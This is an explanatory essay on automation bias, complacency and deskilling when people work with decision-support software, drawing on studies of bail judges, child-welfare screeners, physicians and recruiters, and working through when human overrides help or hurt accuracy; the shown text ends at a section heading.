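# Deference to machine judgment in organisations: how skill is lost and how rules entrench it

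## What deference, automation bias and deskilling mean

Deference to machine judgment means adopting a computer system's output as one's own decision without weighing the case independently. It occurs with *decision-support systems*, software that recommends, ranks or scores while a person formally decides. Radiologists use such systems to help read mammograms, judges to assess a defendant's risk of reoffending, and air-defence crews to classify aircraft. Organisations keep a person in these decisions partly to catch the machine's mistakes. Since at least the early 1980s, researchers have asked whether people can do this, focusing at first mostly on pilots and industrial plant operators.

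### A caseworker and a risk score

In an invented child-protection office, a caseworker reads incoming reports and decides which families get a home visit. The county buys software that gives every report a risk score from 1 to 10 and flags anything at 7 or above for a visit. At first she reads the whole file before she looks at the score, and when the score doesn't fit what she has read, she phones the school or the family doctor. The score mostly turns out to be right. After a year she looks at the score first and skims the file. After two years she acts on the score alone. Then the county issues a rule that staff must accept the recommendation unless they write a justification and get a supervisor's signature.

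She is deferring from the day she acts on the score alone, even if every score that day is correct. *Automation bias* is visible only in her errors. If the software has merged two families' records and flags the wrong one, and she orders the visit, she makes a *commission error* by following a wrong output. If it raises no flag on a report that contains a doctor's note about unexplained bruises, and she closes the file, she makes an *omission error* by failing to act because the system gave no alert. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) makes the same distinction.

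*Automation complacency* means monitoring a system less closely than its reliability warrants. It concerns monitoring more than deciding, and a caseworker can be complacent for months before anyone is harmed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the experimental work, found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. A caseworker who also has to answer the phone and keep appointments works under these conditions.

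Her colleague has the opposite problem. He once saw the software miss a badly injured child and has ignored it ever since, although it outperforms him. This is *algorithm aversion*, which means rejecting a system's output when following it would have been better. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called the neglect of useful automation "disuse" and attributed much of it to false alarms.

*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill through disuse, or the failure to acquire it, because a system does the work. The caseworker forgets which questions get a straight answer from a school nurse, and a recruit hired after the software was introduced never learns them. *Moral deskilling* is the same loss of practised skill in making ethical judgments, such as when a child's safety justifies the distress of a visit.

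A decision-maker makes an *override* when she departs from the system's recommendation. Her *catch rate*, *c*, is the share of the system's wrong outputs that she corrects, and her *spoil rate*, *s*, is the share of its right outputs that she wrongly overrides. If the system is right on a fraction *a* of cases, she decides a fraction *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c* of cases correctly. Her overrides improve on the system's accuracy only when (1 − *a*)*c* is larger than *as*.

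That condition is harder to meet than it looks. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI advice was right on 75% of trials. Participants overrode right advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%, which works out to a spoil rate of about 28% (the share of right advice overridden) and a catch rate of about 39% (the share of wrong advice overridden). They were correct on roughly 64% of trials, but would have been correct on 75% if they had accepted all the advice.

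The sum changes in *unfamiliar conditions*, meaning cases unlike those on which the developers built and tested the system, where its error rate rises. If the same participants kept the same two rates while the advice was right only half the time, their overrides would raise the share of correct decisions from 50% to about 56%. The break-even point lies at an accuracy of about 58%. So the same person, with the same habits, can be a liability on ordinary cases and worth having on strange ones. (People's rates probably would not hold steady in practice, so this only illustrates how the quantities fit together.)

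Suppose a child comes to harm after the caseworker followed a low score, and the family sues. To decide whether she was negligent, the court compares her conduct with the *standard of care*, the conduct it expects of a competent professional. If competent caseworkers all follow the score, following it looks more careful and less risky than departing from it. The court may also apply a *rebuttable presumption*, something it takes as true until the other side produces evidence against it. If the court presumed that the software was working properly, the family would have to find evidence that it was not.

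### Reliance that depends on the record

Deference is not a mistake by definition. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) accept in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that it can be rational, particularly when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task they cannot check at all or within a reasonable time. A rule requiring deference can also be sound. Kahn (2025) describes one in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*. F/A-18 pilots watch a catapult launch closely, but the US Navy instructs them to keep their hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the aircraft's attitude and manual correction makes a crash more likely.

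Justified reliance on a system differs from the worrying kind in that it would change if the system's performance changed. If the vendor updated the county's software and its error rate doubled, a caseworker who relies on the score because of its record would go back to reading files once she learned of the errors, while one who has stopped thinking about it would carry on as before. The two behave identically until the update, so a manager cannot tell from an agreement rate which of them the office employs. The first caseworker also needs somebody to keep the record and show it to her, and an office where everyone accepts every score may have no one checking the outcomes.

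*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much of the later work builds on, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour that trust guides but does not fully determine. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do; overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust falls short of them. The review also defines resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A caseworker whose trust in the software is right on average can still have poor resolution if she trusts it equally on the families it handles well and on those it has hardly seen. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference, which neither high nor low trust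 satisfies by itself.

Jovchevski and colleagues give an example where resolution fails. A loan officer judges a small-business applicant probably creditworthy, without much confidence. The scoring system returns "high risk". The officer knows that the applicant has irregular gig-economy income and that the system's data underrepresent such people. He defers anyway because the system has generally served him well on other people's applications.

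A single error should not shake someone's trust in a system that is right 95% of the time, and a sensible user will keep using it. Jovchevski and colleagues see a problem when errors recur and trust does not change. They do not say how many errors that takes, and it is hard to see how anyone could set a general threshold, since it depends on how good the unaided person is and how much harm a mistake does.

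### Weak and strong automation bias

The same paper distinguishes two kinds of automation bias by what the person did with the contrary evidence. In the earlier example of the doctor's note about unexplained bruises, the caseworker shows *weak automation bias* if she sees no flag and closes the file without opening the note, because she did not look for evidence against the system. She shows *strong automation bias* if she opens the note, thinks the child needs a visit, and closes the file anyway because the software raised no flag.

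Weak and strong bias need different explanations. Weak bias overlaps a good deal with complacency and fits an older account, in which people save mental effort by relying on the machine's cue instead of searching for themselves. Strong bias fits an account based on overtrust, in which the person does the work but then gives the machine's answer more weight than her own. Jovchevski and colleagues call this stance epistemic deference. They compare weak bias to negligence, and they object to strong bias because it changes the reasons a person can give. If asked why she closed the file, the caseworker can only say that the software is usually right, rather than give reasons to do with the child.

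Both kinds assume that contrary evidence was within reach. If the office gives a caseworker four minutes per report, she may have no practical chance to consider the doctor's note, and then the fault lies with whoever set the caseload. The definition judges reach by the expertise that goes with the role, so a caseworker who has lost that expertise still counts as biased, even if she can no longer understand what the note means. Deskilling therefore makes the category harder to apply fairly.

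A sceptic might doubt that strong bias exists, because people who drop their own view for the machine's may simply be unsure of themselves and have noticed that the machine does well, which would make switching sensible. One reply is that calibration depends on what the system can do, not on the user's self-confidence. The main example given is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts gave up their own assessment for the AI's. Switching improved accuracy 29 times and replaced a correct evaluation with an error 38 times.

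Those figures are weaker evidence than the authors suggest. The experts switched in all 67 cases, and the 38 differ from the 29 only in outcome. Still, switching turned out badly somewhat more often than well, so the experts' trust does look a little too high. A trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues gives clearer evidence. Among players who had judged a partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% of a control group cooperated anyway, compared with 44% of those who received contrary advice labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

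The distinction between weak and strong bias affects the choice of remedy. Jovchevski and colleagues favour, among other remedies, a display that shows contrary evidence next to the recommendation. This seems better suited to weak bias than to the strong bias that chiefly worries them, because a person with strong bias has already seen such evidence. It might still work if people take contrary evidence more seriously when the machine shows it to them.

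### Braverman and Bainbridge

The idea of deskilling is older than decision-support software. Harry Braverman, in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), a Marxist study of work, traced deskilling to Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management". In 1880 Taylor began a series of experiments on metal cutting that lasted 26 years and included between 30,000 and 50,000 tests. He identified twelve variables that a machinist had to consider, among them the hardness of the metal, the shape of the tool and the depth of the cut, and he condensed the results into a kind of slide rule that gave the best combination for each step. From then on his machinists had to follow instructions derived from the data, even when their own experience suggested otherwise.

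The slide rule can be seen as a decision-support system with a compulsory rule attached. Braverman called the general principle the separation of conception from execution, in which management does the thinking and workers carry out simplified instructions without understanding the reasons for them. He held that it also applied to mental work, which employers first split off from manual work and then subdivided in the same way. Later readers often reduced the book to a "deskilling thesis", the claim that capitalism forces workers into ever simpler jobs. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that Braverman thought this claim too simple.

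Braverman argued that the loss of skill served a purpose by making workers cheaper and easier to control. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described an unintended loss of skill in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing about process plants, where automatic controls run the plant and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate. The operator is left with the other tasks, including rare emergencies, and loses the routine work that used to keep him in practice.

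Bainbridge argues that manual skills, especially fine timing, deteriorate without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too, because people quickly retrieve only what they use often. An operator who has to take over suddenly also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant, which operators who controlled plants by hand would sometimes come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to acquire. Yet a takeover usually means that something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge also worried that the former manual operators who monitored the first automated plants were relying on skills that the next generation could not be expected to have.

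Monitoring is no easier, because people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making them keep a log does not solve this, since they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Worse, the operator has to judge whether the computer is doing the job well, when the company installed it because it did the job better than the operator. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in operator training, even though they rarely need an operator to step in.

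In her short paper, she argues from other people's studies, and part of the argument concerns manual skills that caseworkers don't have. Her points about memory and checking a superior machine apply more readily to office work than her point about timing.

### From habit to rule

The caseworker's story moves from habit to loss of skill, then to workplace procedure, legal rule and spread to other counties. Each step can lead to the next. When a system is usually right, accepting its score usually works, so acceptance becomes a habit and unused skill fades. Her overrides then get worse: fewer correct the system's mistakes and more replace a right answer with a wrong one. A manager who compares overrides with outcomes then has a legitimate reason to restrict them. Once the county has its procedure, a court that asks what competent caseworkers do will find that they follow the score. Neighbouring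 counties buy the same software and copy the rule.

Jovchevski and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism for part of this process, though they do not measure it in any organisation. When staff must justify at length every departure from the machine's judgment, disagreeing takes more effort, so they do it less. With less practice, they also come to trust their own judgment less, which makes them disagree even less.

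The steps can also come in another order, or stop. Taylor's machinists were given the rule first and lost the skill afterwards. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless management was present, which suggests that people do not always defer out of habit. Kahn and colleagues found that organisations can use the same technology very differently depending on their training and doctrine. Sometimes the incentive comes first and trust never develops. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, many doubted that risk-assessment tools predict behaviour reliably, but preferred to use them because doing so lowered their own professional risk. This is deference without automation bias, so training people to be more sceptical would do little to reduce it.

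A rule can also create the habit. A recruit who joins the county office after the rule takes effect has to accept the scores from the start. After a few years she may well trust them, though she will have had little chance to find out whether they are reliable.

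## When following the machine is the better choice

A county that makes its staff follow the score may be right, and the evidence for such a rule is older than the software. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts, who weigh the facts in their heads, with formulas, which combine the facts the same way every time. Both were used to predict what a person would do, such as whether a parolee would reoffend. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both methods, and in nearly all of them the formula did as well as the expert or better.

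In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas won clearly in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%, with the rest close to a tie. Experience did not help the experts, and they did worse relative to the formulas when the information included an interview.

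Meehl also described when an expert should ignore the formula. Suppose it predicts with high confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the expert knows that he broke his leg this morning. The expert should overrule the formula because it doesn't take broken legs into account. But people also overrule formulas because of facts that only seem as decisive as a broken leg.

### The test for allowing overrides

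Whether staff should be free to override depends on how often they find real exceptions and how often they imagine them. For a yes-or-no decision, the catch rate and the spoil rate settle this, and the earlier sum for correct decisions looks like this when it counts errors instead:

final error = machine error − (machine error × catch rate) + ((1 − machine error) × spoil rate)

The first bracket holds the errors that staff catch and the second the right answers that they spoil. If they always follow the machine, both are zero. (The decision has to be yes-or-no because rejecting a wrong answer then always gives the right one. A doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may choose another wrong one.)

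In an invented example, a county's software is wrong on 5% of reports. Its caseworkers correct 60% of the software's errors but also overturn 4% of its right answers. Out of 1,000 reports, the software gets 50 wrong. The caseworkers correct 30 of these but overturn 38 of the 950 it got right. That leaves 58 errors instead of 50, so always following the software would have been better. Although the caseworkers are careful enough to leave 96% of right answers alone, they add more errors than they remove because right answers are so much more common than wrong ones.

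Now suppose unfamiliar conditions raise the machine's error rate to 20%. Out of 1,000 reports, the caseworkers correct 120 of the machine's 200 wrong answers and wrongly change 32 of its 800 right ones. The final error rate is 11.2%, compared with 20% if they always followed the machine, so letting them use discretion is far better.

With these two rates, overrides reduce errors only if the machine is wrong on more than 6.25% of reports. In a mix of ordinary and unfamiliar reports, they reduce errors overall once more than about one report in twelve is unfamiliar. The office would make even fewer errors if it allowed overrides only on the unfamiliar reports, provided that someone can tell which those are.

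The example holds the catch rate fixed, which is generous because skill that fades through disuse would lower it. How much this matters depends on the machine's error rate. With a 4% spoil rate, staff would need to catch 76% of the machine's mistakes to break even at 5% machine error, but only 16% at 20% machine error.

### Bail judges who override an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides the best evidence that real overrides can fail this test. It covers 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large American city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended, and recommended release or detention. The judges could override the recommendation and did so in 18% of cases, including more than half of those where the algorithm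 recommended detention.

These overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers used the court's rota, which assigned cases more or less at random, so every judge faced a similar mix of defendants. They plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's defendants against the judge's release rate, then extended the line to a judge who released everybody. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that leniency alone did not count against a judge.

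An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69% did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants, although that figure has a standard error of 14 percentage points. Overall, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, about 15% of its average level. Of the defendants whom the judges released, 15.9% went on to misbehave, which is higher than the estimated rate of 14.7% if every defendant had been released.

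The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as much experience as the others, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

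Letting the good judges override the machine and making the rest follow it would require knowing which judges are good. Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to identify them, even though the average judge in the sample decided about 600 cases. A county office that sees fewer cases per person would find this even harder.

These judges also had little chance to find a broken leg. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, also points out that 62 judges is a small sample. I would not expect the 90% figure to hold in a court where judges hear evidence, but the result does show that experienced officials can override the machine often, for years, and make things worse.

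### Combinations of people and AI

The pattern in bail decisions is common in other settings. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, in standard deviations), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23).

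The average matters less than how the results differed depending on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance below the AI's own (g = −0.54). When the person was better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. If so, human review is least useful to an organisation when the AI outperforms its staff, which is also when the organisation has the most reason to buy the software.

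It is unclear how stable the overall loss is. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, with almost entirely new studies, and again found that people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

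Trials with doctors also suggest that following the machine can be the better choice. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials, two by Goh and colleagues and one by Everett and colleagues. In the earliest, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the later two, AI help improved doctors' performance, but doctors with AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

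In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, saw an AI's answer with its sources, and could then change their own. Over 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. On the 192 questions with the necessary figures, the AI alone was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would probably have done better by copying it. Most of the gap came from rejecting good advice. When the physicians were wrong and the AI was right, they switched only 64.3% of the time. These were exam-style questions, though, and a doctor can learn more from a patient than from a paragraph of text.

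### Screeners who caught a glitch

People do sometimes catch the machine's mistakes at work. The clearest case comes from a real office like the caseworker's, a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. From August 2016, software gave most calls a risk score from 1 to 20, and workers decided which calls to investigate. For the highest-risk group, the screen showed a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop the call. The county later found that a glitch had fed wrong inputs into the software, making some scores too high or too low. The researchers recalculated the scores and looked at what the workers had done.

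Workers sent 66% of all calls labelled "mandatory" for investigation, but only 57% of those labelled by mistake. They did better with scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others, which is a good sign that the workers had noticed real trouble.

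The screeners could look up families' histories in the county's records, which still held the correct information when the software misread it. They had also learned to make these decisions before the software arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether later recruits would do as well. The screeners had a phone call and a database, while the bail judges had little besides the report, which probably explains much of the difference in how well the two groups did.

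Still, the study does not show that discretion beat always following the score. The workers investigated most of the wrongly labelled families. Nor can anyone calculate a spoil rate from the figures. Workers were supposed to consider factors besides risk, such as a recent investigation of the family, so dropping a high-scoring call for that reason was not a mistake.

### What average accuracy leaves out

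Average accuracy can hide poor performance on rare cases. In the invented example, if one report in fifty is unfamiliar, the office makes fewer errors overall by always following the software, but its error rate on the unfamiliar reports rises from 11.2% to 20%. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the unfamiliar reports are about.

The choice also depends on whether staff can do better than the machine on these cases. *Confirmation bias* cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which people working with an AI did not beat the AI alone on unfamiliar examples in any of three tasks. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) gave 48 physicians an AI for interpreting heart sounds and made it malfunction more and more. The physicians' accuracy fell along with the AI's, even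 when they had to commit to their own answer first. The formula predicts some fall even with a steady catch rate, as in the step from 5.8% to 11.2%. A fall is harder to excuse where the physicians were performing better than the AI, but their accuracy fell there too.

An average error rate also does not show whether many cases share the same error. Suppose the county's software fails on families who have recently moved from another state, because it cannot read their old records. An error rate of 5% could then mean that the same families get a wrong score every time, in every office that uses the software. Twenty caseworkers with the same average error would probably make different mistakes, so a family that one of them misjudged might do better with the next. If the caseworkers all follow the software, the family loses that chance. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study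 of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations gave no significant protection.

A vendor can fix an error in a shared tool once for everyone, but no single update can correct the separate errors of twenty caseworkers. Human overrides can also be systematically biased. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites research finding that Kentucky judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, and that racial disparities in release grew after the state introduced its risk tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable effect in Allegheny County.

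Some disagreements with a machine are about values, and accuracy cannot settle those. The override formula counts a needless visit and a missed injury as one error each, but few people would weigh them equally. Angelova and colleagues' bail study compared judges and algorithm at the same release rate. This tested who was better at ranking defendants by risk, not how many people a court should lock up to prevent one missed hearing. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an analysis of preliminary data from the first randomised trial of a pretrial risk score, suggests that the tool's recommendations may have been harsher than necessary. A court could accept both findings by adopting the algorithm's ranking and choosing a more lenient cut-off.

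That compromise would not satisfy everyone. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes a view that people are owed a decision about their own case, and that a human decision is more legitimate than one made by rule. Someone who holds this view may accept a few more errors to keep a human making the decision. But the number of errors matters, and in the bail study some of them harmed defendants, since the judges detained many people whom the court could have released without raising the misconduct rate.

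Officials often have to give reasons as well as get the answer right, but this is an argument against opaque scores more than against deference. If a caseworker orders a visit and tells the mother only that her family scored 8, the mother has no facts to dispute. Had the caseworker cited three unexplained absences that the school reported in March, the mother could have shown that her son was in hospital. The bail algorithm added up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions, and the judges could see the full list. A judge who followed it could therefore tell a defendant which facts had counted against him, and the defendant could point out any that were wrong.

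## How repeated agreement becomes a habit

The hypothetical caseworker gradually reads fewer files in full, without ever deciding to stop. Reading a file takes her twenty minutes and confirms the score nineteen times out of twenty, and she also has calls to answer and a court report due. So she skims the files with middling scores, hears of no harm, and skims more of them.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explains this kind of drift through attention. People have limited attention and tend to direct it where it is useful. A reliable system, a heavy workload and a trusting disposition all make them more inclined to look elsewhere. They then know less about the case in front of them, but nothing visibly goes wrong while the system is right, and each uneventful week strengthens the inclination. Noticing a failure weakens it, but people who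 check less also notice fewer failures, and a wrongly closed report may never come back to the person who closed it.

People can also stop paying attention to evidence that is in front of them. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of highly computerised aircraft fly scenarios in which they could make automation-related errors. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there. An office that logs only whether staff opened the file would count someone who made this mistake as having checked.

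### Missed events and wrong instructions

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999, and Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty students sat at a simulated flight display and used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, which took constant attention, while also watching four gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers told the students that the aid could err and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

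On the six silent events, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Almost a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none. Yet students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, 88.7 against 83.7, because they did much better on the 88 events where the aid was correct.

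Too much faith in the aid's accuracy does not explain these errors well. The students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time on each of the two measures, yet they still followed it. The attention account fits better, though not perfectly. If the aid had freed attention for other tasks, the students who had it should have done better with the joystick, and they did not.

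Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had tested the attention account more directly in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Their participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in when it missed a fault. For some participants the system's reliability stayed constant, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. The first group caught about a third of the system's failures, and the second caught about four-fifths. The gap appeared after roughly 20 minutes. When people only had to monitor, they caught nearly all the failures in either condition.

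People supervise an erratic machine better than a steady one because they keep seeing that it can fail. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reproduces this effect in a connectionist computer model of human performance, which is built from networks of simple connected units. This suggests that people could become complacent without deciding to trust the machine.

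In Skitka's experiment, students managed a joystick while monitoring gauges, and a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody reacted. A student could miss a failure without having monitored too little, because nobody can manage a joystick and watch every gauge all the time. However, the students without the aid worked under the same conditions and missed almost no failures.

The "automation" in these early experiments was a script that displayed messages, so the error rates are not evidence of what any real system could do. But the way people responded to a system that was usually right may carry over to today's systems.

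That response is hard to train away. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. They concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. The conclusion about automation bias is slightly too strong. In a separate experiment with one- and two-person crews, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense because people can learn to distrust an instruction on the screen, but when an alert is missing, there is no instruction to distrust. Having a second crew member did not reduce either type of error.

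Mosier and colleagues found that telling pilots they would have to answer for their performance had no significant effect either. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people.

### Why a better system gets less checking

Suppose the county's software is wrong on 20% of reports, and that reading the full file always reveals the mistake. A caseworker who reads every file, at 20 minutes each, will find an error every 100 minutes on average. If the vendor cuts the error rate to 1%, she will find one about every 33 hours. Each error is as easy to spot as before, but she now reads about 99 files where the software was right before she finds one.

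Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a small mathematical model of this problem. A recruiter sees a machine's signal about a candidate and works out the probability *P* that the candidate is good. She can choose the more likely answer without further effort, and she will be right with probability *P* or 1 − *P*, whichever is larger. Or she can study the application, which guarantees the right answer but takes effort *C*, leaving her a payoff of 1 − *C*. She therefore studies it only when *P* is between *C* and 1 − *C*.

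Let *C* be 0.1. If the machine makes her 88% sure, she studies the application and gets it right. If a more precise machine makes her 93% sure, she accepts its answer and is wrong 7 times in 100. So the more precise machine leads to more errors on cases like this one.

The recruiter is better off not studying the application, because that is worth 0.93 to her and studying it would be worth 0.90. Only her employer has reason to complain, since the errors harm it while the effort of studying applications falls on her. The model also assumes that a recruiter who makes the effort always judges correctly, which overstates recruiters' accuracy. Dell'Acqua notes that if these recruiters could still make mistakes, accuracy would first fall as the machine improved and then rise above its starting level.

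He tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applications for a software job on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter to get either no recommendations or recommendations from a system that was right always, about 85% of the time or about 75% of the time. He told those who got recommendations how accurate their system was.

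Recruiters with the 75% system spent longer on each application than those with the 85% system and followed its recommendations less often. Their decisions were also slightly better, but the difference was significant only on a ten-point score that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. Most of the benefit from the weaker system came from the more experienced recruiters. With the better system, they did worse than their less experienced colleagues, apparently because they kept going against its advice.

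The finding about effort is more convincing than the finding about accuracy. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, estimates from the paper's regression tables that recruiters were right about 72% of the time without AI, 75% with the weaker system and 74% with the stronger one. The stronger system alone would have been right 85% of the time, so its users would have done better by accepting every recommendation without checking. To end up at 74%, they must have rejected at least an eighth of its correct recommendations, even if they caught none of its mistakes.

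Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, because it only just reached significance and the instructions described the two systems in different words as well as different numbers. He is more optimistic about the results for time and effort.

Even a real fall in the catch rate may not increase the total number of errors. Suppose the county's software is wrong on 20% of reports and caseworkers correct 60% of those errors, leaving machine errors in 8% of reports. If an update halves the software's error rate to 10%, more errors would get through only if the catch rate fell below 20%. That is possible, but no experiment described here has shown so steep a fall.

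### Wrong advice from language models

In June 2025, researchers began a randomised trial in which one group of physicians received advice containing deliberate errors from a large language model and the other received error-free advice. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants and graders who did not know which group a physician was in. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the participants had training in AI and used the model voluntarily. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the abstract of a talk on four studies of doctors and language models, concludes that physicians remain vulnerable to automation bias when the models err.

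Comparing doctors who receive wrong AI advice with doctors who receive error-free advice doesn't isolate automation bias. The first group may do worse because the advice misleads them, which is automation bias, or because they lack the correct advice that helped the second group. Separating the two effects would require a group with no AI or a record of what each doctor thought before seeing the advice.

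In 48 decisions in Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physician gave up the right answer in 17 of them (35%). The researchers argue that indiscriminate deference would have produced a figure close to 100%. That seems fair, but giving up about a third of correct answers when a machine disagrees is still a problem. The AI's mistakes arose naturally rather than being assigned at random, so they may have clustered on questions where the right answer was less secure anyway.

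These models are also becoming outdated. Chanda and colleagues used Llama-4 Scout for the physicians' part of the study, although GPT-5 did far better in their tests. On questions drawn from recent case reports, GPT-5 without the search tool answered 77% correctly and Llama 4 answered 51%. A doctor working with a newer model should see fewer errors and so get less practice at spotting them.

### An hour in the laboratory and a year in the office

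The students in Skitka's experiment spent a little over an hour on the task, and Dell'Acqua hired his recruiters for an hour. Missing a gauge after 40 minutes is a lapse, and calling it a habit would require evidence that the person keeps deferring over months, and continues to after the system gets worse.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, make a similar distinction between overreliance, which is a failure of judgment in a single instance, and overdependence, a pattern of letting the system replace one's own judgment and learning. Each can reinforce the other or occur alone. A caseworker might accept one absurd score and never do so again, while another might depend on the software for years and, by luck, never accept a wrong score.

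There is very little evidence about how repeated agreement becomes a habit. In Dell'Acqua's hour-long experiment, recruiters in every group got faster as they went along, but their accuracy hardly changed, so he saw no sign of growing carelessness. Outside the laboratory, Kahn and colleagues describe how Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot driving system in 2016 and reported missing motorway exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. US regulators later examined nearly a thousand crashes and concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. But crash files don't show how any one driver's attention changed from month to month, and watching a road is a different task from assessing a report.

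Habitual deference is not inevitable. In the best evidence from an office, the Allegheny County screeners used their software daily and still noticed many of its distorted scores.

A proper test would follow the same staff for a year or more, keep an independent record of when the system was wrong, and measure how quickly staff agreed with it less often after its accuracy fell. Until someone does this, the claim that lapses seen in the laboratory become habits in the office rests on a plausible mechanism and a handful of cases.

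### Remedies at the screen

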